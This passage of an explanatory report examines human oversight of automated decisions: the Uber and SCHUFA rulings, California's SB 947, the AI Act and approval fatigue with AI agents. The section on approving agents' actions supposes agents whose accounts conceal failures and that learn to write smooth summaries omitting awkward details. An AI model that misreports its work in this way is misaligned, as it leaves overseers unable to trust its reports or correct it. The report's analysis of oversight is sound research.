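The court also held that drivers subject to such decisions have a right to learn which factors counted and roughly how much weight each had. Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold everything. But the court limited this right to fully automated decisions, so a company that adds a real human reviewer no longer has to give this explanation. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final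 decision. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated.

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million over automated blocks on drivers' accounts. The investigation began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection regulator. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or when it blocked them temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that regulators have issued only one larger fine under the GDPR, and that Uber is appealing.

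### California's SB 947

A law that covers only fully automated decisions gives employers a reason to add a person to the process, even one who contributes little. California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, also covers decisions made mostly by software with a person taking part. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it the first such law in the United States. Employers must comply from 1 July 2027.

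The law applies when an employer disciplines or dismisses an employee with the help of an "automated decision system". This means any program built on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially affects people. Ordinary databases and calculators do not count. The employer's duties depend on how far it relied on the system. The table summarises the final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

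| Employer's reliance on the system | Employer's duties |
|---|---|
| Sole | The law forbids the decision |
| Primary | Have a person corroborate the decision; give the employee written notice; describe the employee's data on request |
| Less than primary | None of these duties, but the employer may have to prove in court that its reliance was not primary |

The reviewer who corroborates the decision may use the data behind the system's output or other relevant evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output to discipline or dismiss anyone if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it. On paper, this gives the reviewer authority to stop the employer from relying on the output.

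The duty to corroborate is still fairly easy to meet, because the reviewer may rely on the same data as the software. Suppose a warehouse program recommends dismissing a picker for too much idle time. A reviewer who opens the scanner log and adds up the minutes has checked the decision against "data that was collected or used to produce" it, as the law allows. This would catch an error in the sum or a log that belonged to someone else, but not that a broken conveyor had kept the picker waiting. The reviewer could discover that by talking to the picker, but the law does not require this.

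The law also does not define "solely" or "primarily", so an employer might argue that a score was only one of several factors and avoid the duties altogether. But once someone has shown in a civil case or an official proceeding that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A manager who can explain a dismissal without mentioning the score would help the employer's case, so employers may want managers to keep some judgement of their own.

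The employer must send the written notice with the decision, disclose in it that it relied primarily on software, confirm that a person reviewed the decision and name someone to contact. The employee may also ask for a meaningful description of the data used. Employees have these rights even though a human has reviewed their case, which avoids the gap that Metikoš criticised in the Dutch ruling. But the employer has to name a contact only after it has made the decision.

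Earlier drafts of the bill were stronger. In June 2026 it still required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also covered independent contractors, so drivers like the four in Amsterdam could have used it even if they were not employees. The final text covers only employees. The successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' right to sue for themselves and replaced a copy of the worker's data with a description of it.

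The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors now enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer broke the rules in 300 dismissals, as many as Amazon made in Baltimore, and each counted as one violation, the penalties would total $150,000. A large company could easily afford that, though a court can also award punitive damages and legal costs. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that itself protects workers from algorithmic management.

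Business groups opposed the bill, saying that it ignored the technology's benefits, burdened firms of every size and exposed them to costly lawsuits over small mistakes. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, partly because it would have required notices about even "the most innocuous tools" and restricted the use of customer ratings, which he considered a useful way to reward good workers. The narrower law lets employers use software to assign work and to monitor and rate employees, subject to a few specific bans, such as one on inferring an employee's race, religion or other protected status. It regulates only the last of a manager's six tasks in any detail, although the first five largely determine who faces dismissal.

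### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The drivers in Amsterdam did not have to be Uber's employees to win, because the GDPR protects anyone whose data a company processes. Many other rights, such as protection from unfair dismissal, depend heavily on employment status. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires member states to introduce a rebuttable presumption of employment by December 2026 (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026, *The EU Platform Work Directive*). Where the presumption applies, the burden of proof shifts from the worker to the platform, which must show that the worker is self-employed.

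Platforms may often succeed in having their workers classed as independent contractors. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber drivers were independent contractors. It gave weight to signs of entrepreneurship, such as several sources of income, personal liability and freedom to work for other platforms. France had reached a similar conclusion in July 2025.

The directive also regulates algorithmic management directly. A human being must make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account, even if the worker is self-employed. As with the GDPR, it is unclear how much that person must contribute to the decision. Directives take effect mainly through national laws, and the deadline for those laws has only just arrived, so there is no record yet of how platforms and courts will apply them.

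### Workers who supervise AI agents

Some workers now do a version of the manager's job, giving instructions to AI agents and checking the results much as a supervisor would with junior staff. In April 2026, a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported on its study of more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, workers in the cases the group examined spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. Some of those systems were not AI agents, so the study is only indirect evidence about people who direct agents.

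Supervising an agent can be a promotion or a loss for a worker, and the best guide to which is probably how much authority the worker has. A manager of people can usually decide what to delegate, set a deadline and send bad work back. Suppose an employer introduces an agent to work with two insurance claims handlers. One gains authority, because she decides which claims the agent may settle, sets its spending limit and can withdraw it from a type of claim that it handles badly. The other has to approve 200 of its drafts a day and has lost the power to decide how to settle a claim.

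Workers who supervise agents may not be paid more for doing so. Firms have traditionally promoted good workers to jobs with more responsibility and higher pay. Supervising agents brings some of that responsibility, but the employer may regard the agent as a tool that makes the job easier. Workers are in a better position to ask for more money if few others can tell good output from bad.

The MIT group found no consistent pattern in how the systems changed the skills that jobs required. Some workers may need to know more about the business to direct an agent well, while others need only follow a checklist. Even when a job demands more skill, it can give workers less chance to learn it, as the trial with programmers suggested.

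Supervising a software agent is a less attractive role than managing junior staff. A junior colleague can explain a decision, answer for a mistake and eventually take over some of the manager's responsibility. An agent may produce an explanation, but an employer cannot discipline it or hold it liable. The worker who supervises it may therefore have a manager's responsibility for its output, but nobody to share that responsibility with.

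## How human review turns into routine approval

Organisations that use software to make or recommend decisions often appoint a person to check the results. Uber had a risk team review suspected fraud, and California's SB 947 will soon require many employers to have someone corroborate a dismissal that is based mainly on software. A reviewer protects people only by correcting bad decisions. A reviewer who lacks the time or evidence to find them, or who is penalised for objecting, will end up approving nearly everything.

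### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm from a system less likely or less severe. Signing every file does not by itself do either. To change outcomes, a reviewer needs enough time, competence, authority, information that does not come from the system, and freedom to disagree without a penalty.

Suppose a benefits office buys a program that recommends whether to pay each disability claim, and an official reviews every recommendation. The office probably wanted to clear claims faster, and it will lose much of the time saved if officials read every file in full. Its managers therefore have a reason to set daily targets that leave time for little more than a glance at each file. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026), a social psychologist, argues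 that time pressure and productivity targets push people from examining a system's output towards routinely accepting it. Spatola's own research linked the use of systems that give direct answers with growing reliance on them. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

The official also needs evidence to compare with the recommendation. If the program has misread a doctor's letter and the official sees only the program's summary, the refusal will look well founded. Baum and Laux point out that two people with the same formal role can form their judgements differently, one independently of the system and the other through it. An official who reads the letter first can notice the mistake, while one who starts from the summary can check little more than whether the recommendation follows from it.

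Competent officials need to know the subject well enough to decide a claim unaided, which becomes harder as that skill fades. They also need to know where the program tends to go wrong, but they can't easily learn this if the office never tells them which of their approvals later proved mistaken.

An official's authority to override an automated system can be weaker in practice than on paper. Green (2022) reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that some American agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This requirement may prevent careless overrides, and Green thinks researchers should test whether it does. But it also makes disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing, which takes one click.

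Even an official with full authority may be discouraged from disagreeing with the program. Overriding a recommendation takes longer than approving it, so each override reduces the number of claims the official clears. The official is also personally responsible for a mistaken override, but may be able to blame the program after approving a bad recommendation.

Meeting one of these needs does not make up for missing another. For example, giving an official an hour per claim helps little if the official can read only the program's summary.

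### A day of 400 claims

Review can fail even when the reviewer looks at every case. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 400 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. The system errs in 2% of cases, so 8 of its decisions are wrong and 392 are sound. The reviewer catches 10% of the errors and wrongly reverses 1% of the sound decisions, which corrects about one error and introduces about four.

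The reviewer then approves about 7 errors and overturns about 4 sound decisions. That leaves about 11 wrong decisions for the day, 3 more than there would have been without review. Because sound decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, even a low rate of mistaken reversals can add more errors than review removes. This reviewer would have to catch about half of the errors to leave the total unchanged.

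The same reviewer could instead spend the day on 40 randomly chosen claims, at 12 minutes each. Suppose the extra time raises the share of errors caught from 10% to 90%, while the rate of mistaken reversals stays at 1%.

| | No review | All 400 claims, 72 seconds each | 40 random claims, 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the system | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
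| Sound decisions the reviewer overturns | 0 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong decisions at the end of the day | 8 | 11.1 | 7.7 |

The careful review covers a tenth of the claims but corrects almost as many errors as the hurried one and does far less harm. More importantly, it helps the office learn about the system. A sample of 40 claims has a 55% chance of containing at least one error, and a week's sample of 200 has a 98% chance. If several errors share a cause, such as a form that the program misreads, engineers can fix it for every later claim. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight, to distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs.

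The drawback of sampling is that 360 claimants a day get a decision nobody has checked. A rare but serious error could stay outside the sample for months. The table also counts all wrong decisions equally. If the one error the hurried reviewer catches would have taken away a family's income, and the mistaken reversals only delay some small payments, reviewing everything could still be worthwhile.

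The example also shows why the rate of overrides is a poor measure of review. The hurried reviewer reverses about 5 decisions a day and a perfect one would reverse 8, so both agree with the system at least 98% of the time. Yet according to Green, European and British regulators have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. A reviewer could satisfy such a regulator by reversing more decisions that were correct. A manager who audited the hurried reviewer's work would find that only about one reversal in six was right, and so would have a reason to discourage reversals altogether.

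### Targets per day and time per target

In the claims example, we can calculate the time per case only because we know that one reviewer handles all the cases and how many hours that takes. People who judge military review by the number of strikes in a day often don't know how many reviewers there were or how long they worked.

Baum and Laux note that debates about autonomous weapons have long used the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" because a person's role can affect whether an attack is lawful. Many people in those debates support requiring "meaningful human control", but according to Green there is no consensus on what it entails. One obvious question is how much time a person spends on each target.

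The number of targets an army strikes in a day doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each one. Suppose an army strikes 600 targets in a day using software that proposes them. If one person checked them all, working 24 hours without a break, each review would average 144 seconds. Fifty reviewers working eight hours each would average 40 minutes per target, or 8 minutes per proposal if they also rejected 2,400 others. Staff might also have examined many of the targets weeks earlier, or several officers might have had to approve each one.

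Estimating review time requires the number of reviewers, their hours, the proposals they rejected and the dates they did the work. Reviewers also need more than time. Forty minutes may not help someone who has only the outdated photograph that the software used.

### What policies ask and how people perform

Governments have often required human oversight without evidence that it works. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and material on contested risk-assessment tools used in American courts and child welfare. The documents took three approaches to oversight.

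| Approach | Documents | What it asks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Some human involvement, or safeguards where there is none | Even superficial involvement may avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | A person who is free to depart from the algorithm | People often depart from it in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A reviewer who can disagree, understands the system and weighs all relevant information | None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely |

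Twelve of the documents in the first group also let people ask for human review after an automated decision. This puts the burden of asking on people the decision has already harmed, and many of them will not know they have this right or have the means to use it.

Green then compared what these policies expect with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people perform the required functions badly. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition thought the computer's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. The officers were supposed to check the matches and did not have to follow them.

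Judges tend to make a different mistake. In several American jurisdictions, they frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so racial disparities in detention grew after courts introduced the scores. An override is not necessarily an error, because a judge may know something important that the score leaves out, but a pattern of overrides that falls more heavily on one race at the same measured risk is harder to defend.

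Telling reviewers to trust algorithms less might therefore help the police officers but make the judges' decisions worse. Both groups had enough authority to disagree with the algorithms but often misjudged when to do so.

An evaluation that Green cites, however, found that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of the errors made by a tool they use. The tool estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. Supervisors have full discretion over which reports of neglect to investigate, and staff may learn things from a caller that the tool does not use. All this evidence on officials dates from 2021 or earlier, so it shows how people handled the tools of that time.

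Courts can also give reviewers instructions that are impossible to follow. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it may only accompany sentences that judges would have passed anyway, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. A judge who follows the ruling cannot tell whether agreeing with the score is good practice or relying on it too much.

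### When people add accuracy

Experiments on people working with AI give a broader test of whether a human check helps. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

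People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in that review used the same design for different tasks, with an AI system that was 73% accurate in each. The table gives the results for two of the tasks.

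| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI alone would make 270 mistakes and a person using it would make 310. The AI alone would also make 270 mistakes on 1,000 birds, but a person using it would make 100. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits both results.

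Employers have most reason to automate a task when the machine is better at it, but those are the tasks where a human check is least likely to improve accuracy. This gives some support to Bainbridge's view that people can't effectively supervise a computer that decides better than they do, although the bird experiment shows that a machine and a person can correct each other's mistakes when the person knows the subject.

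Most of the AI in the 2024 review was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The results are much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

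The comparison with the better performer rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. It is also slightly biased against the human-AI combination, because chance helps determine whether the human or the AI looks better alone in any one experiment. The researchers checked only small samples of their agents' work by hand. Even so, two largely separate sets of studies found results in the same direction.

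Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. But in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. The analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the better results, because the studies that divided it may have differed in other ways.

Evidence on explanations is mixed. People gained more from AI in the 2026 analysis when it explained its output, but the 2024 review found no such effect, and some of the studies Green cites found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. A Stanford University analysis that Spatola describes may explain some of the difference. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task and people have a reason to make the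 effort. A reviewer with 72 seconds per claim may lack both an explanation that is easy to check and a reason to check it.

These experiments measure average performance, but an organisation may want a reviewer for other reasons. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy might still prevent a few disastrous errors or take account of hardship that the system ignores. The organisation would need evidence that its reviewers do this.

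### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

If an organisation reviewed only a small random sample, most people would get a fully automated decision, which European law often restricts. Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Uber drivers relied on, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Organisations that want to avoid this restriction therefore have a reason to add a person to the process, whether or not that person improves the decisions.

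Regulators anticipated that human review could become routine approval. EU guidance on the GDPR says that oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and the British regulator has said that a decision still falls under Article 22 if someone has merely "rubber-stamped" it. Neither specified exactly how much the person must contribute.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related problem in December 2023 in *Case C‑634/21*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe and passes the result to lenders. If only the bank's refusal of a loan counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say it had merely supplied a number and that Article 22 did not apply to its scoring.

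The court rejected this division and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, and treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumventing Article 22.

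Under Baum and Laux's test, a bank employee who has to approve each refusal is in the loop, because no refusal goes out without that approval. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a court also has to ask how much the score influenced the outcome, which is closer to asking whether the employee could have changed it.

The ruling gives no percentage below which a lender no longer "draws strongly" on a score, though a lender that follows the score in 99% of cases clearly does. As in the claims example, agreement does not by itself show that the score influenced the decision. An employee who studies each application and independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate score will have the same record as one who follows the score without reading the application. To show the difference, a lender needs evidence of how its employees reached their conclusions.

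### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act asks for more than a person's presence. The European Commission's *Article 14*, its online text of the provision, requires providers, the firms that develop AI systems or have them developed, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some public services. The people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

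- understand its capacities and limits and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

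Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act demands a different kind of human involvement from Article 22 of the GDPR. Lawyers commonly read Article 22 as requiring a person whose contribution is necessary for the decision, so a clerk who must click "confirm" on every refusal might satisfy that reading while being unable to correct anything. Article 14 calls for someone who is prepared and able to correct a system that could run without them. An attentive supervisor who watches a reliable system and rightly leaves its decisions alone could meet this requirement.

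Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover reviewers' competence and authority. They do not set a minimum time per case, require evidence from outside the system or protect a reviewer who often disagrees, though a regulator could interpret "necessary support" to include some of this. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can display an on-screen warning about over-reliance, but the employer sets the daily target. Making reviewers aware of the bias may not help much either, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that it persisted despite training and instructions.

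The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each catches 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 81% of false matches still get through, compared with 90% for one reviewer. If each catches 80%, only 4% get through, compared with 20% for one reviewer, so the second reviewer helps much more when reviewers are good. The rule has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum when it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

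None of these oversight duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, so a benefits office could use an older program for several more years before Article 14 covers it.

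Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The bodies that write them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates.

Regulators will also have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has an override button and that staff attended a course, but it can't show how many wrong outputs reviewers catch. That requires measuring what reviewers do when they are given wrong outputs.

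### Approving an AI agent's actions

A claims reviewer sees one finished recommendation at a time, but an AI agent takes many steps towards a goal and may ask its user to approve some of them. An agent repairing a website, for example, might make dozens of requests to read folders, run tests and edit files before it asks to delete a database. If every request appears in the same kind of box, a user who has just approved the harmless ones may approve the deletion too.

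Mitchell and colleagues describe users who repeatedly approve requests to keep an agent working and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Developers call this approval fatigue. Some of the evidence comes from developers' accounts of dull hours supervising coding agents. These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how often it leads someone to approve a harmful action.

Agents make most of a reviewer's needs harder to meet. They can produce plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them. Much of the user's information comes from the agent's own account of its work, which may be wrong or conceal a failure. Each refusal also delays work the user wants finished. Experienced programmers respond with shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These assumptions save time and are often right, but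 they fail when oversight is most needed.

In August 2026, Mitchell and her co-authors argued that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. People who use AI for long periods tend to look for less evidence and do less of the reasoning themselves, so these abilities weaken. A more capable agent needs correction less often, so its overseer gets even less practice. Bainbridge saw the same problem in automated plants.

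The argument combines two kinds of decline, fatigue and lost skill, and the evidence for fatigue is stronger. Fatigue can set in within a single session and should ease with rest. Lost skill would last longer, but the two colonoscopy studies disagree about it. Much of the research also concerns people who use AI to do a task, and reviewing an agent's work could preserve more skill than handing the task over completely. The slogan is a plausible warning about long-term oversight of agents, but researchers have not followed overseers for long enough to confirm it.

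Poor oversight could also affect the agents. Developers often use people's ratings and approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour agents that write smooth summaries and leave out awkward details, which would make later reviews even harder. Mitchell and her co-authors present this loop as a risk and do not claim to have observed it.

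They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. The difference is real, but users may still learn which requests deserve attention, just as experienced programmers have learned which code to read closely.

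Others argue that better-aligned AI, meaning AI that more reliably does what people intend, will make close oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that agents flexible enough to serve many users will always make some errors. Fewer errors would still weaken the case for checking everything. If the system in the claims example erred in 0.2% of cases instead of 2%, it would make about four errors in a five-day week. A reviewer who caught all of them but reversed 1% of sound decisions would overturn about 20 sound decisions, or five for each error prevented.

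The balance can be different for an agent, because a user who refuses a harmless step often loses only a little time, while a deleted database may be lost permanently. This favours asking for approval before the few irreversible actions, and much less often for the rest.

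## What is lost when oversight is only nominal

A reviewer who approves nearly everything corrects few mistakes, but correcting mistakes is only one of the reasons lawmakers and organisations put people into automated systems. Some of the other reasons require a person with real power over the outcome, while others require only that someone be present. The loss from nominal oversight therefore depends on why the reviewer was there.

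### Nine roles for a person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop may fill, often several at once. The first two columns of the table follow their list. The other two are about a reviewer who approves whatever the system proposes.

| Role | What the person is there for | Can someone who approves everything fill it? | Who may lose when review is nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
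| Corrective | Fixing errors, fitting decisions to individual cases, countering bias | No | People who get wrong or unfair decisions |
| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it fails | Only if the failure is too obvious to miss | Everyone who depends on the system |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for decisions | Yes, if the person understands the system's reasons | People who need reasons to contest a decision |
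| Dignitary | Showing respect for the people affected | Doubtful | People whose case nobody has considered |
| Accountability | Making sure someone answers for the outcome | In name only | The reviewer, who may take the blame |
| Stand-in | Showing that someone has done something about the risks | Yes | The public, if it mistakes the gesture for protection |
| Friction | Slowing the system down | Yes, as long as approving takes time | People who wait longer for a decision |
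| "Warm body" | Keeping a job for a person | Yes | Customers or patients, if the person makes results worse |
| Interface | Helping people use the system | Yes | People who think the person can change the decision |

Besides catching plain errors, an overseer can correct for assumptions that don't fit a particular case. Software might estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. That is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. A doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate, but that correction is lost if the doctor simply accepts the figure.

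An overseer who fails to correct errors can still slow a process down. Suppose a fault makes a benefits program refuse every claim that includes a scanned letter. If the refusals go out automatically, the office could send thousands overnight. If an official has to click on each one and gets through 400 a day, complaints may start to arrive while most of the refusals are still waiting. The delay limits the harm even though the official has noticed nothing, but it also makes everyone else wait longer. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could slow high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within millionths of a second, by requiring a person to approve each trade.

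An official whose role is to justify a system's decision needs to understand the decision but does not need the power to change it. If the official can tell a claimant that the program found no letter from her doctor, she can send one. An official who does not know why the program refused the claim can only offer a plausible guess, which may lead her to collect the wrong evidence.

Whether a nominal reviewer protects anyone's dignity depends on why a human decision is thought to be more respectful than an automated one. On one view, a person's involvement shows respect in itself. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker view easier to accept, that human involvement matters because a person can consider the individual's circumstances or give them a chance to object. A reviewer who does neither adds nothing on the weaker view. Even on the stronger one, approving a file that nobody has read seems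 to show little respect.

The warm-body role is unusual because it exists for the benefit of the person in the loop. In 2023 California legislators passed a bill requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving lorry. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) reports that supporters presented it both as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 lorry drivers. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel, a law professor, supports the vetoes and argues that letting a driver override the system could make the roads less safe.

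Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role a human operator is meant to fill, partly because people often defend jobs by claiming that the jobholders will correct errors. An operator who is there to correct an automated lorry's errors needs training and enough time to react, while one who is there only to keep a job needs neither. If the law does not specify the role, nobody can test whether the operator is filling it.

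### When a person only appears to decide

Several of these roles depend on what other people believe about the reviewer. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a person has meaningful influence on a decision from whether they appear to, which gives four combinations.

| | A person influences the decision | No person influences it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to** | "Manifest humanity": a doctor uses imaging software to reach a diagnosis | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk announces a decision but cannot change it |
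| **No person appears to** | "Faux automation": a remote worker steers a robot that seems to drive itself | "Full automation": a machine draws lottery numbers |

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who refuses to register a visitor's car because the insurance card is on a phone instead of on paper. The clerk has no authority to make an exception. A clerk in this position, or a reviewer who cannot change outcomes, is like a skeuomorph, a design feature left over from an older version of something, such as the shutter click on a phone that has no shutter.

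The visitor thinks a good argument might work, and spends time trying to persuade someone who cannot help. If the refusal had been openly automated, the visitor might have looked for a formal appeal straight away. The public also loses something, because voters who believe that officials still make a decision have little reason to ask whether they want a machine to make it.

Faux automation hides people who do have influence. In 2017 users of Expensify, an app that reads receipts for expense claims, learned that contract workers were transcribing some of them. Receipts can contain sensitive information, and users had thought only a machine would see it. Google's Duplex, an assistant that phoned restaurants to make bookings, also relied on hidden staff. In 2019 Google said a person started about 25% of the calls and staff intervened in about 15% of the rest, so people took part in roughly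 36% of all calls.

Customers who do not know about these workers cannot object to their conditions. Expensify used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where workers earned about $2 an hour on average, according to a study that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite. Hidden work also leads people to complain about the wrong thing. If a human moderator wrongly removes someone's post, that person may campaign against automated moderation, although better automation might have prevented the mistake.

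It is sometimes defensible for an automated system to appear more human than it is. Many patients would want a person to tell them that they are dying, even if software made the prognosis, and a care robot that seems human may comfort an elderly person. This comfort does not depend on anyone having power over a decision. The appearance does harm when people rely on a human overseer to protect them and the overseer has no real power over the decision.

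### The case that nominal oversight is worse than none

Green argues that policies requiring human oversight give "a false sense of security" and so help flawed algorithms into government. Set out in full, the case that nominal oversight is worse than none has three premises:

1. A nominal reviewer catches few of the system's errors.
2. The reviewer's presence leads officials and the public to accept a faulty system that they would otherwise reject or insist on fixing.
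3. It weakens other safeguards, because courts, regulators and managers rely on the reviewer instead.

If all three are true, the people affected may be worse off than if the organisation had admitted that nobody was checking.

The research on police officers, judges and laboratory volunteers gives the first premise considerable support, but a case from Michigan seems to contradict it. The state's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. The program sent questionnaires to electronic mailboxes that people often did not check, accused those who did not reply of fraud, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44% when a person reviewed them.

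Review alone probably does not explain that gap. Without review, 93 of every 100 accusations were false, and with a reviewer involved, 44 of every 100 were still false. To achieve that reduction through review alone, a reviewer who kept all 7 true accusations would have had to reject all but 5 or 6 of the 93 false ones. Reviewers that accurate would hardly be nominal, so the cases they handled may well have been stronger from the start.

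A reviewer who fails to catch errors is useless, but that failure alone does no harm. The hurried claims reviewer added errors by overturning sound decisions, which someone who approves everything cannot do. The argument that such a reviewer does harm therefore depends on what other people do because the reviewer is there.

Whether weak oversight is better than none also depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose staff used to get 30 of every 1,000 claims wrong, and a new program gets 50 wrong. A weak reviewer catches 5 of those errors, leaving 45. If the office would have used the program anyway, the reviewer has prevented 5 errors. If legislators allowed the program only because a person would check it, the reviewer's presence has led to 15 more errors than under the old process. If the program got only 20 claims wrong, the same false reassurance would have helped claimants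 by replacing a process that made more errors.

### Whether a reviewer wins people over

Experiments show that people can think better of a process when they hear that a person makes the final decision. In *Humans versus machines*, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) gave a random sample of people in Germany short descriptions of decisions about bank services, jobs, early release from prison and support for the unemployed. In some, a program decided alone. In others, a person made the final decision after receiving either a recommendation or information from a program. Each respondent saw four descriptions, and 3,930 people gave usable ratings of fairness.

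Participants rated a recommendation followed by a human decision about as fair as a mainly human decision, and fairer than a decision by the program alone. This preference was stronger in some settings than in others. In the unemployment example, participants read only that an employee made the final decision. The text did not mention how long the employee had, what evidence the employee saw or how often the employee disagreed with the program. A benefits office with a nominal reviewer could describe its process in the same words.

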